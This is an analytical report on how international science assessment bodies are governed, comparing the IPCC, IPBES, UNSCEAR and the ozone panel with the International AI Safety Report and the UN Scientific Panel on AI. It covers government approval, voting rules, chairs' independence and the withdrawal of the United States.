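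### The dispute over the seventh assessment

Governments can also control a report without changing its text, by delaying agreement on when it will be published. The IPCC started its seventh assessment cycle in 2023, and since 2024 its member governments have failed at six meetings in a row to agree on when the three main reports should come out. They settled the timetables of the two previous assessments "with little difficulty", according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*.

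The date matters because of the global stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that will end at a climate summit in late 2028. Basu (2026) writes in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* that many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports finished in time for the stocktake. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, arguing that a longer schedule would protect scientific rigour, ease the burden of reviewing drafts and let more countries take part.

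The case for the slower schedule is stronger than it may sound. The IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, so finishing in 2028 would leave them about three years to write the reports. By October 2026, delegates had narrowed the choice to four timetables. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), written for the Third World Network, a campaign group sympathetic to the slower schedule, lists all four. Two would finish everything in 2028, and two would run into 2029. Even the faster two would deliver the reports on impacts and mitigation after the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028.

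The October meeting in Addis Ababa ended without a decision on the timetable or the budget. Money was already short because the United States had left the IPCC, as Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) explains. On 4 December, after three days of online talks, governments approved a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, called the tone constructive. Robert Vautard, co-chair of the working group on physical science, told *Le Figaro* that the official announcement was "misleading" because the work would continue under very difficult conditions, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

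Skea had warned that all three reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments agreed on the schedule before the end of 2026 (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026). They have now effectively missed that deadline. The countries that wanted a slower schedule may therefore get it without persuading the others, because under a consensus rule a failure to decide helps whoever prefers delay. An AI panel can avoid this problem if its founding resolution fixes the publication date, so that governments don't have to agree on one each time.

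### Three other models

Other bodies give governments different amounts of control. The table compares the IPCC with the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) and the two main UN-linked panels on ozone and radiation.

| Body | Members | Cycle | Role of governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | 195 governments | Five to eight years | Approve the outline, and the summary line by line |
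| IPBES | About 150 governments | No fixed cycle; most assessments take two to four years | Approve the outline, and the summary line by line |
| Scientific Assessment Panel (ozone) | Scientists who report to the 198 parties to the Montreal Protocol | Four years | Appoint the co-chairs and agree on topics, but do not approve the text |
| UNSCEAR (radiation) | 31 states, each represented by a scientist | Yearly meetings; large studies take several years | Choose the delegates, who approve the text |

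Governments founded IPBES in 2012 and modelled it on the IPCC. A panel of 25 scientists, five from each UN region, oversees its work and selects the authors, mostly from government nominees. As at the IPCC, governments approve each summary line by line, so one objection can hold it up. But IPBES members commission separate assessments on subjects such as pollinators or invasive species, so a dispute over one need not delay the others. An AI panel that issued short papers on single subjects would have the same advantage.

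In the radiation committee, UNSCEAR, each member state instead picks a scientist to represent it, along with advisers. The secretariat and outside consultants prepare drafts, the delegates review and approve them at the yearly meeting in Vienna, and the General Assembly receives the result without editing it. The weakness is that a government can send a loyal official with a physics degree, and an outsider may not be able to tell whether that person's objection to a paragraph is based on the evidence or on instructions from the foreign ministry.

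Scientists control the text of the ozone panel's reports. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty limiting chemicals that damage the ozone layer, appoint the panel's co-chairs and tell the panel which questions matter to them. The co-chairs recruit authors and reviewers, and the scientists finish the report, including its summary, without negotiating the text with governments.

### What made the ozone panel work

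The ozone treaty is probably the most successful environmental agreement ever made, though the ozone problem was unusually easy to solve. People who want an independent AI panel like to cite the treaty because it succeeded without its scientists needing governments to approve their wording.

Some of the credit does belong to the design. The treaty obliges its parties to review their controls at least every four years in the light of the latest assessments, so every report reaches governments when they have a decision to make. They also don't need to ratify a new agreement to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. A two-thirds vote is enough if they can't reach consensus. The original treaty only cut CFCs, the main group of ozone-destroying chemicals, by half. After the panel's first assessment, in 1989, the parties agreed to phase them out.

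The nature of the problem helped at least as much. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could develop and sell substitutes. Scientists could measure the chemicals in the air without asking anyone's permission. Rich countries expected more skin cancer among their own citizens, and from 1990 they paid into a fund that helped poorer countries switch. Governments had signed the treaty before scientists had firmly linked the hole over Antarctica to CFCs, and before the panel existed in its present form, so the panel's reports cannot explain the original agreement.

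Methyl bromide offers a rough test, because the treaty and its expert panels stayed the same while the problem got harder. The pesticide destroys ozone, but for some crops farmers had no equally good replacement. Developed countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005, apart from exempted uses. The United States, whose strawberry and tomato growers relied on it, obtained exemptions for years afterwards. Independent assessments were just as available as they had been for CFCs, but progress was slower because a powerful country had more to lose.

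Advanced AI resembles CFCs in one favourable respect, in that a few companies dominate production. In most other respects it looks more like methyl bromide, because nobody has a safer product that does the same job and governments see large economic and military benefits in going ahead. The ozone panel shows that scientists can have influence without line-by-line government approval of their text, but it is much weaker evidence that this influence can overcome strong national interests.

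### The Oxford voting proposal

In April 2025, while UN members were negotiating over what became the UN Panel, three Oxford researchers proposed a compromise between the IPCC's rule and full independence. Governments would vote on the annual report, but no single state could hold it up (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*).

Their design has two main bodies. An expert committee of 15 to 20 people, none of them currently working for a government or an AI company, would write the report with help from four working groups. The General Assembly would elect a council of 40 states for three-year terms, and this council would approve the experts' appointments and then the finished report. Each UN region would have three or four guaranteed seats on the council, and by custom the leading AI countries would always have a place.

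The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it. Any state on the council could add a footnote saying that it disagreed, much as a state can attach a reservation to a treaty. If the council could not reach consensus on the final report, two-thirds would also have to approve it.

Two-thirds of 40 is 26.7, so 27 votes would carry an amendment. The report would also need 27 votes, which means that 14 states could stop it, since only 26 would remain. The difference from a consensus rule is large:

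| What a government wants | Oxford proposal | Consensus among 40 states |
|---|---|---|
| To record its disagreement | 1 state can add a footnote | 1 state can ask for this if consensus fails |
| To change a sentence that the experts wrote | 27 states must agree | 1 state can hold the sentence up until others give way |
| To stop the whole report | 14 states must refuse | 1 state can refuse |

Suppose the experts wrote that tests of a leading Chinese or American model had missed a dangerous capability. Under consensus, the country concerned could block the sentence by itself. Under the Oxford rule, it could only add a footnote, and readers would see both the finding and the name of the government that disputed it. Any 14 states that trusted the experts could protect the sentence, because its opponents would have at most 26 votes.

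These figures assume that the council counts all 40 members. If it counted only states that were present and voting, as the General Assembly does, abstentions would make it easier both to change the report and to stop it. With ten states abstaining, 20 votes would change a sentence and 11 would stop the report. A council that adopted this rule would have to decide which way it would count votes, because many governments would prefer to abstain on a dispute between the United States and China.

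A more serious weakness of the proposal is that a group of 14 states, though unable to change a single sentence, could threaten to reject the entire report unless the experts softened one. The pressure that consensus puts on each line would then return through bargaining over the whole report. The proposal by Morse and colleagues partly protects against this, because its working groups would already have published preliminary findings every six months. Rejection of the annual report would be an embarrassment, but the evidence would still be public.

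Blocs could be a problem too. If the council mirrored the UN's membership, the bloc of 134 developing countries would hold about 28 of its 40 seats, just enough to rewrite the report without anyone else's support. An American administration would consider this before agreeing to take part, even though these countries disagree about a great deal and China's interests in AI are very different from Malawi's. It might ask for a rule that also required some support from both developing countries and the rest. The ozone treaty has such a rule. When its parties vote to tighten controls, they need a majority among developing countries and another among the rest.

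Settling a question of fact by vote is also strange. Morse and colleagues point to civil aviation and nuclear energy, where councils of 36 and 35 states oversee highly technical work. But those councils mostly decide on budgets and standards, and a standard is partly a matter of choice. Whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon doesn't depend on what 27 governments think. The council could reduce the damage by printing the experts' original sentence beside any amended version, so that readers could judge the change.

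Governments did not adopt this plan, and no council can amend the text of the UN Panel's reports. The voting rule is still a useful fallback if states later ask for more control.

### When approval is worth the cost

The main argument for approval is that governments find it hard to reject a text they have agreed to sentence by sentence. *Governmental Approval*, a study of the practice, opens with a remark from 2009 by Rajendra Pachauri, then chair of the IPCC, who told world leaders that their own governments had approved the panel's latest report "and therefore have full ownership of its contents". Approval also makes officials learn the subject. Hughes describes how a ministry commenting on a draft has to read it, consult other departments and form a national position, so that some civil servants know the report well by the time it comes out.

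But ownership binds governments less than Pachauri suggested. In October 2018 they approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at a climate summit in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the same report. The United States has since left the IPCC. Approval helps somewhat, because it makes disputing the science embarrassing for a government, but a government willing to bear the embarrassment can still ignore the science.

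The drawbacks of government approval are the delay and the risk that governments will remove what matters most. *Governmental Approval* warns that governments sometimes make reports less relevant to policy, the opposite of what approval is supposed to achieve. The record of the IPCC's summaries suggests that this happens in a minority of cases, but those tend to be the cases where a finding has clear consequences for particular countries.

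Government approval works best when the science changes slowly and rests on a large body of published research. The text is then still correct after months of negotiation, and authors can answer a hostile delegate by citing the studies behind a sentence. Approval is also useful when governments are about to negotiate a treaty and need a common starting point. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, served this purpose for the climate convention of 1992.

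Current AI research meets few of these conditions. Under the IPCC's normal rules, its three rounds of review take at least 22 weeks, not counting the time to revise the drafts or hold the approval meeting. At the current pace of AI progress, a finding about what models can do could be out of date before delegates discussed it. A delegate who wanted to weaken a sentence about loss of control could also truthfully say that the research was limited, and the authors would have little to answer with.

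Government approval would do less harm to the parts of an AI assessment that change slowly, such as definitions, methods for counting incidents and the list of questions for the next report. Rival governments would also benefit from agreeing on these before a crisis. If a panel wants governments to approve something, it could start with these parts and leave findings about the latest models to the experts.

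## Running a report under an independent chair

Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, chairs the Safety Report. He makes the final decision on every sentence, and there is no approval meeting. Governments can comment through the experts they nominate, and those experts can record objections, but they cannot block or rewrite the text. The UK government announced these rules in February 2024 and called them "inspired by best practice" at bodies such as the IPCC. They share the IPCC's commitments to objectivity and transparency but give governments much less power.

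### How the rules divide the work

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) describes five roles:

- The chair decides the scope, the choice of writers and the content, including the wording of the final version.
- The writing group drafts the text. The chair appoints its members, who share the credit.
- Senior advisers, whom the chair also appoints, guide and support the writers.
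- The secretariat, which the British government's AI institute hosts, recruits the writers, advises the chair on whom to pick, collects the comments on drafts and coordinates the edits that follow.
- The Expert Advisory Panel, whose members governments and international organisations nominate, meets at least twice per report and comments on drafts.

If panel members disagree about the content, the chair and the secretariat look for a version that everyone can accept. If they can't find one, the chair decides. The panel then sees a near-final draft, and any member who still objects can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix but cannot hold up the report.

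These rules formally applied only to the first report, in its interim and full versions, and Britain was supposed to review them before any later edition. No revised version seems to have appeared. The UK government (2025) said that the January 2025 edition followed the same rules and that the chair and the panel had agreed to them. By July 2025, with the next edition in preparation, the government had updated only the list of panel members.

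The working method has become more elaborate. For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) divided the drafting among lead writers, chapter leads and a larger writing group. Subject specialists read early drafts, and a combined draft then went to the panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. Bengio and colleagues describe the panel's contribution as "technical feedback only" and say the team had joint discretion over the content under the chair's leadership. That wording suggests a more collective process than the 2024 rules did, but the only published procedure would still let Bengio decide if he and the writers disagreed.

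### What happened to Ireland's objection

Only one of the 32 panel members who advised on the interim report recorded a dissent. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) includes two objections from that member, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, the country's research funding agency.

The first was the complaint about the negative tone. Seoighe accepted that the text described the future of AI as open, but thought its language could suggest that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. Policymakers might then give it less attention. Seoighe did not dispute any particular finding, so Bengio could not have settled the matter by checking a study.

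The second objection was about coverage. Seoighe wanted future editions to examine the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the flow of information, along with the regulations that might limit the harm. He also called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

Both objections appeared on page 86, between the chair's closing note and the glossary. A minister who read only the executive summary, which started on page 9, would probably have missed them. At the IPCC, Ireland could have delayed the summary over the same points.

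The next edition, which the UK government published in January 2025, opened with a more positive statement, that "most of the time, in most applications", AI helps people and organisations be more effective. This may have been a response to Seoighe, who was still on the panel, but the published record doesn't link the two. The request for broader coverage was less successful. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, and left fairness and human rights mainly to others, such as the UN Panel, though they kept a section on manipulation and added one on human autonomy.

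Neither full edition lists a section for differing views in its contents, though members could still ask for a footnote. The panel may have been satisfied, or its members may have seen little point in a note at the back. Outsiders can't tell which, because the rules don't require the secretariat to publish the panel's comments. The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments along with the authors' replies. If the Safety Report did the same, readers could see which objections changed the text.

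### What the chair and the writers have put on record

The contributors to the first two editions stated jointly that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". They described some of these disputes, such as one in the interim report between experts who thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome and others who thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. But readers could not see who held which view, or how many people were on each side.

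Bengio has also added signed notes. In the one in the interim report, he defended the decision to cover only general-purpose AI and explained that the team had excluded private-sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest. The exclusion was incomplete because governments choose their own panel nominees, and Japan had chosen Hiroaki Kitano of Sony.

A second note shows what an independent chair can do at short notice. Writing on the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had done far better than earlier models on several difficult tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a two-page note ahead of the key findings, warning that progress might stay fast or accelerate and that readers should keep the new results in mind when reading the risk assessments. He admitted that until recently he had thought one of the results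 was out of reach.

AI has improved quickly since then, so the warning has held up well. An assessment that needed government approval could hardly have included it in time. But the note was one person's interpretation of results that a company had just announced, and it appeared near the front, while Ireland's objections had appeared at the back of the previous edition.

### Three editions compared

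| | Interim, May 2024 | First full edition, January 2025 | Second edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 75 | 96 | Over 100 |
| Nominating states | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Nominating organisations | EU, UN | EU, OECD, UN | EU, OECD, UN |
| Secretariat | UK AI Safety Institute, with Mila | UK AI Safety Institute, with Mila | UK AI Security Institute (the same body, renamed), with Mila |
| Pages before the references | 90 | 229 | 156 |
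| Main changes | First edition, without company reviewers | Companies and civil society groups review drafts; more attention to gaps in the evidence | Focus on emerging risks; scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute |

The second edition is shorter partly because Bengio and colleagues restricted it to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They argued that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest, and that a narrower report would complement the UN Panel's work. But the UN Panel had only just started, so for several months neither body gave governments an up-to-date assessment of subjects such as bias and privacy.

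Letting companies review drafts gave the writers access to people with inside knowledge of the leading systems. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both full editions, and OpenAI joined them for the second. The Chinese developer Zhipu reviewed the first, but no Chinese developer is listed as a reviewer of the second. Company reviewers have no more power over the text than governments do.

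### China stayed, but the United States left

Britain offered places on the panel to the countries it had invited to the Bletchley summit, which included China, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda but not Russia, South Africa, Argentina or Pakistan. The rules called for Britain to reconsider the membership after every summit, but no new country joined after those in Seoul and Paris, and the OECD was the only addition.

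China's nominee to the panel for the first two editions was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Chinese scientists have also contributed outside the panel. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University have been senior advisers to all three editions, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, has been a writer on each.

Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce was the American nominee for the first two editions. On 4 July 2025 the UK government still listed an American member, Abby Warren, a lawyer in the same department, and the report's interim updates in October and November 2025 referred to 30 countries. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026 without the United States, and Bengio and colleagues counted 29 nations. Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to support the final version. The United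 States therefore probably withdrew in the last weeks before publication.

The American government does not seem to have explained its decision, and the Department of Commerce did not respond when a journalist asked. The decision seems more likely to reflect a general retreat from international bodies than dislike of the content. The United States left the Paris Agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026, and a government that objected only to certain passages could have asked for a note, as Ireland did. The administration had also made its view of AI safety clear a year earlier, when Vice President JD Vance told other leaders at the Paris summit that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025).

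Publicity for the second edition made the loss easy to miss. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026) described the report as "backed by" a panel with nominees from "more than 30 countries and international organisations". The total was accurate, since the panel had nominees from 29 states and three organisations. But "backed by" overstates the panel's support, since its members provided technical comments and did not endorse the report's approach to policy.

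The withdrawal had little effect on the report's scientific credibility. Publication did not require the US government's consent, and researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and other American universities still helped write the report.

The damage to the report's legitimacy is greater, because the country with the leading AI companies no longer takes part officially. If a Chinese negotiator cites the report, an American counterpart is likely to answer that Washington never supported it. The United States also lost the chance to have its nominee question the draft and brief colleagues on it before publication.

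### Does the chair's outlook shape the report?

Bengio is one of the best-known scientists warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. In his personal essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he appealed to the precautionary principle, the idea that serious but uncertain dangers call for early action, and argued that society was still not taking the extreme risks seriously enough. A critic could reasonably ask whether someone with such firm views should decide what a neutral assessment covers and who writes it.

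A passage in the interim report's conclusion supports this concern. It stated that the precautionary principle implied "an urgent need to broker consensus" and to spend resources on understanding and addressing the risks. Many people would agree, but this is a judgement about what society should do, and the rules require neutrality on policy.

The choice of writers raises a similar question. About ten of the second edition's 33 writers worked for organisations specialising in AI's risks or long-term effects, such as SaferAI, Apollo Research and Forethought. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and also warns of catastrophe, was a senior adviser to both full editions. Yann LeCun, the third winner, who has strongly dismissed such fears, is not among the named contributors to any edition. This may simply be because he worked for Meta during most of this period and the interim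 team excluded company employees.

Almost all of the 33 writers also worked in Europe or North America, with Ng as the clearest exception. Developing countries are much better represented on the panel, which can only comment. Their representatives can therefore tell the writers what is missing, but have little part in deciding how to frame the subject.

Bengio's defenders can point out that governments asked for a report on safety, and that each edition says it does not try to cover all of AI's benefits. Some prominent sceptics have also taken part. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who has long criticised predictions of AI catastrophe, was a senior adviser to all three editions, and his collaborator Sayash Kapoor helped write the two full ones. The findings are often cautious too, which suggests that Bengio was not determined to alarm people. The February 2026 edition, for example, concluded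 that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control.

Bengio also tries to keep the two roles apart. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview for the launch of the second edition, he said he was speaking as a researcher, not as chair, when he argued that countries had a rational interest in an international agreement on AI. This is good practice, though few people reading a headline will notice the distinction.

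These replies answer the charge that Bengio excludes people who disagree better than they answer the charge that he gives catastrophic risks too much space. A sceptic on the writing team can correct an exaggerated sentence about loss of control, but the chair decides whether bias gets a chapter. At the Delhi summit in February 2026, the sociologist Alondra Nelson, another senior adviser, urged attention to wider harms such as manipulation, anxiety about jobs and damage to social cohesion, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

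### What governments have done with the report

Governments have given the report plenty of public support. Each edition has a foreword by a British minister and a minister from a country about to host an AI summit: South Korea in 2024, France in 2025 and India in 2026. Britain also expects panel members to promote the findings at home. Australia's government, for example, republished the second edition by Bengio and colleagues on its website and named the Australian panel member, Liming Zhu. In China, the state-owned newspaper China Daily covered the same edition.

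This shows that officials know about the report and are comfortable being associated with it. Evidence that it changed a decision is much harder to find. At the Delhi session, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, responded to Bengio's remarks on harmful AI-generated images by describing a law that requires online services to remove such images once notified. But Singapore had passed the law the year before, and Teo did not credit the report with it. The clearest known use is by other experts, who drew on the first full edition in writing the Singapore Consensus on research priorities.

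The report leaves readers to work out what its findings mean for policy. According to Digital Watch, Bengio suggested in Delhi that scientists could add policy options, with the likely consequences of each, without recommending one. This would help a ministry with few AI specialists. But the choice of options can favour a policy even when nobody recommends it, and a chair with Bengio's public views would face more suspicion over the options than over the science. A separate group, with its own chair, could write the options after the assessment is complete.

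### The price of speed

The main benefit of this design is speed. Bengio's team published the interim report about six months after the Bletchley summit, and the first full edition less than two months after the writing ended. Because one person was responsible for the whole text, the writers could also state a finding without adding a qualification for each government. The early pace limited what the interim report could cover, and Bengio acknowledged that it left out many important issues or covered them only briefly.

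The design also makes the report dependent on Bengio. The rules include no procedure for choosing, replacing or removing a chair, and no term limit. The British government picked him, and he has led all three editions. Meanwhile, he has chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, founded LawZero, a non-profit developing its own approach to safe AI, and become co-chair of the UN Panel. Each role brings useful knowledge, but anyone who distrusts his work in one of them has a reason to distrust the report too.

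The report also depends on Britain as its host. British officials help recruit the writers, collect the panel's comments and coordinate the edits, so they could influence the text long before the chair makes a final decision. Bengio wrote that Britain had agreed to give the scientists complete independence, and there is no evidence that it broke this promise. But the Crown owns the copyright, and outsiders often see the report as British. Even Princeton, whose researchers had contributed, called the first full edition a "U.K. government report" in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025).

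A change in British policy shows why this matters. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A year later, the report the institute supports no longer had a section on bias. Bengio attributed the narrower scope to extensive consultation, and the creation of the UN Panel is a good independent reason for it. But a government that already distrusted Britain could easily suspect that Britain had influenced the decision, and the published record contains too little about the consultation to rule that out.

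Governments could reduce these risks without giving themselves a veto. They could appoint the chair for a fixed term and add a co-chair from another region with a different view of AI risks. The two chairs would need a rule for settling disagreements, such as printing both positions side by side. Governments could also offer panel seats to countries that were not at Bletchley. More members would mean more comments to answer, but the report need not take much longer, because no member could block the text.

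## Running a panel appointed by the UN General Assembly

The UN Panel has a stronger claim to speak to every country than the Safety Report does, because the General Assembly appointed the 40 people who have the final say on its text, while the Safety Report leaves that decision to one scientist picked by one government. But the Panel's members have to agree with each other, they depend on the UN for staff and on donors for money, and their founding resolution omits many of the rules they need.

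### What the resolution lays down

The founding text is the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, which member states adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. These are its main rules:

- The Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in their personal capacity and do not represent a government or an employer.
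- The UN Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 names, and the Assembly appoints them. The criteria are expertise in AI and related fields, a mix of disciplines, and balance between regions and genders. Nominations from governments receive "due consideration".
- No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.
- Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep these disclosures up to date.
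- The members elect up to three vice-chairs and two co-chairs. One co-chair must come from a developing country and the other from a developed one.
- The Panel reviews existing research and writes one report a year, which may not prescribe policy. It can add thematic briefs when it sees a need.
- The Panel presents the report at the Global Dialogue, and its co-chairs brief the Assembly up to twice a year.
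- The Panel and the Dialogue deal only with non-military AI.

Because of the limit on nationality, the United States and China have only two members each, the same number as Germany, even though their companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Another 34 countries have one member each. This keeps the AI powers from dominating the Panel on paper, but nationality is a poor guide to where members work. Hoda Heidari, who counts as Iranian, and Adji Bousso Dieng, who counts as Senegalese, are both at American universities, Heidari as a professor at Carnegie Mellon and Dieng teaching at Princeton.

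The military exclusion affects civilian subjects too. The Panel's preliminary report covers the risk of criminals or terrorists using AI to make biological or chemical weapons, but leaves out the same risk where it concerns the military.

The resolution contains no procedure for settling disagreements or reviewing drafts. It requires members to disclose conflicts of interest but does not specify what should happen when a member has one.

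### How much say governments wanted

Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, described the argument over government influence in a June 2026 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. The developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and play a larger part in nominating its experts. Richer states fiercely opposed any channel for government influence.

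Both sides had good reasons. Developing countries depend on AI systems they did not build and cannot inspect, so they wanted some control over the body that would assess those systems. The richer states could cite the IPCC, where governments have removed important findings and delayed whole reports.

Under an early draft of the resolution, dated 15 May 2025, a committee of 20 would have chosen the panel's members, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). A new plenary of governments would have elected ten of the committee's members, and the Secretary-General would have appointed the other ten.

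Negotiators later dropped the committee, which would have given governments a permanent role in running the Panel, and left the selection to the Secretary-General. They also tightened the rules on who could sit on the Panel. The late additions listed in Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* include a ban on UN employees, a limit of two members per nationality and a firm duty to disclose interests.

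Governments kept strong influence over the Panel through the General Assembly, which may reconsider the terms of both the Panel and the Dialogue at its 82nd session. That session opens in September 2027, while the Panel's members serve until February 2029. No government can change the text of a report, but the Assembly could rewrite the Panel's mandate if the Panel displeased enough governments.

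### The vote on the members

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, about 65 for each place. Staff from the UN's technology office, its telecommunications agency (the ITU) and its education and science agency (UNESCO) reviewed the applications. The Secretary-General then recommended 19 women and 21 men.

The Assembly would normally have appointed the panel's members without a vote, but the United States asked for one. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote, so the overwhelming majority included only about three-fifths of the UN's members.

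The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. According to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, the delegate also complained that the selection had not been transparent and said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

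The complaint about authority is weak, because the Panel cannot regulate anything. The complaint about selection is stronger, because the UN has named the criteria and the reviewers, but its *FAQ* does not explain why these 40 people were chosen over more than 2,500 others.

Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated. Ukraine's delegate said the expert had close links with Russian institutions and helped run a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not vote against that expert alone.

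The Panel's two American members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, kept their seats despite American opposition because they do not represent their government. This is an advantage over the Safety Report, which lost its American seat when the United States withdrew.

### Writing a report in four months

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026, elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs, and published its preliminary report on 1 July, 120 days later. In between, it met in person once, for three days in Madrid in April, and held more than 60 virtual meetings. Most members attended two or three meetings a week.

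The co-chairs explained the method to the Assembly on 19 June, in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). It worked as follows:

1. The members agreed on seven subjects and formed a working group for each. They ranked the groups and joined the ones where they could contribute most.
2. Each group wrote its own findings. Any member could read another group's drafts and attend its meetings. A volunteer kept each group on schedule but had no extra say over the text.
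3. The whole Panel met weekly to discuss problems.
4. After Madrid, an editorial group with at least one volunteer from each working group handled urgent decisions and coordinated the drafts. Its meetings were also open to everyone.
5. At the end, every member had time to read the whole report and either sign off or refuse. A refusal would have appeared at the end of the report but could not have stopped it.

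Nobody refused. Bengio said the members had created the last step in Madrid after asking what would happen if one of them disagreed strongly enough to stall the whole report. The step prevents a single objector from vetoing the report, as one can under the IPCC's consensus rule.

The timetable left no room for anything like the IPCC's three rounds of outside review. The Panel described its report as a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts, and Bengio told the Assembly that the Panel might set up a mechanism for this. It is therefore puzzling that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said in the launch release from the United Nations (2026) that the realities in the report were now "independently verified". The Panel had independently reviewed other people's research, but nobody outside it appears to have checked the report before publication.

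### What "broad consensus" leaves out

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its preliminary report as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. This lets the 40 members publish quickly, because a specialist in child safety, for example, can sign the report without having to defend its forecast about AI agents.

The formula also makes the findings harder to interpret, because a reader cannot tell whether 25 members agreed with a sentence or 39. Bengio said the members sometimes limited themselves to points on which "a sufficient majority" agreed, but the Panel has not said how large that majority must be.

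Ressa told governments that 40 scientists who must agree "build toward the center", and that the report was therefore "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". This is a useful warning against treating a gap in the report as reassurance. But it is accurate only if everything the members left out was more alarming than what they kept. Some members may have thought the final text already exaggerated the dangers, and calling the report a floor leaves out their doubts.

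Ressa also said that members could record that they were unable to support a particular wording, and that such dissent "stays visible". It may have been visible to the other members, but the published report attributes no objection to anyone. A refusal to sign off would appear in print, but that is a drastic step for a member who objects to only one paragraph. The Safety Report's rules are better in this respect because they allowed Ireland's nominee to record two specific objections without rejecting the rest of the report.

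A text that 40 people can accept may also end up vague. Salvaggio (2026) makes this criticism of the Panel's definition of AI in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. The report describes AI systems as machine systems that, broadly speaking, "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio argues that this wording obscures the people who design and train the systems, and that governments may repeat the omission in their policies. The report does discuss those people elsewhere. It attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment, and notes that only a handful of actors train the most advanced models. But a ministry drafting a law is more likely to borrow the definition than these passages.

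### The first Global Dialogue

The Panel presented its findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Dialogue is a discussion that lasts at most two days. Its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia in 2026, write a summary afterwards, so governments don't approve the Panel's report or negotiate a joint response to it. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, more than 3,000 people took part in the 2026 Dialogue, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers.

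Delegates had only five days to read the report before the meeting. South Korea had asked in June to see it in advance for this reason. The Panel's website offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full report only in English and French, even though the report warns about AI leaving most languages behind.

The response was warm but general. The EU's representative called the Dialogue "a unique moment" in a statement published by the EU's diplomatic service, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (EEAS, 2026). In their summary, the co-chairs returned several times to gaps between countries, skills and infrastructure, human rights, and the protection of children. These themes are closer to what developing countries had asked for than to the Panel's central warning about safeguards.

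China and the United States came to Geneva with opposite views of the Panel. In June China had praised it, warned against an "AI iron curtain" and asked for practical recommendations to help developing countries. The bloc of developing countries also asked for recommendations, although the resolution does not allow the Panel to prescribe policy. Bengio explained that making them would quickly politicise the Panel. The United States, which had voted against the Panel's members in February, did not speak at the June meeting. Brookings concluded later in July that the summer's AI summits had revealed a widening divide between the two countries.

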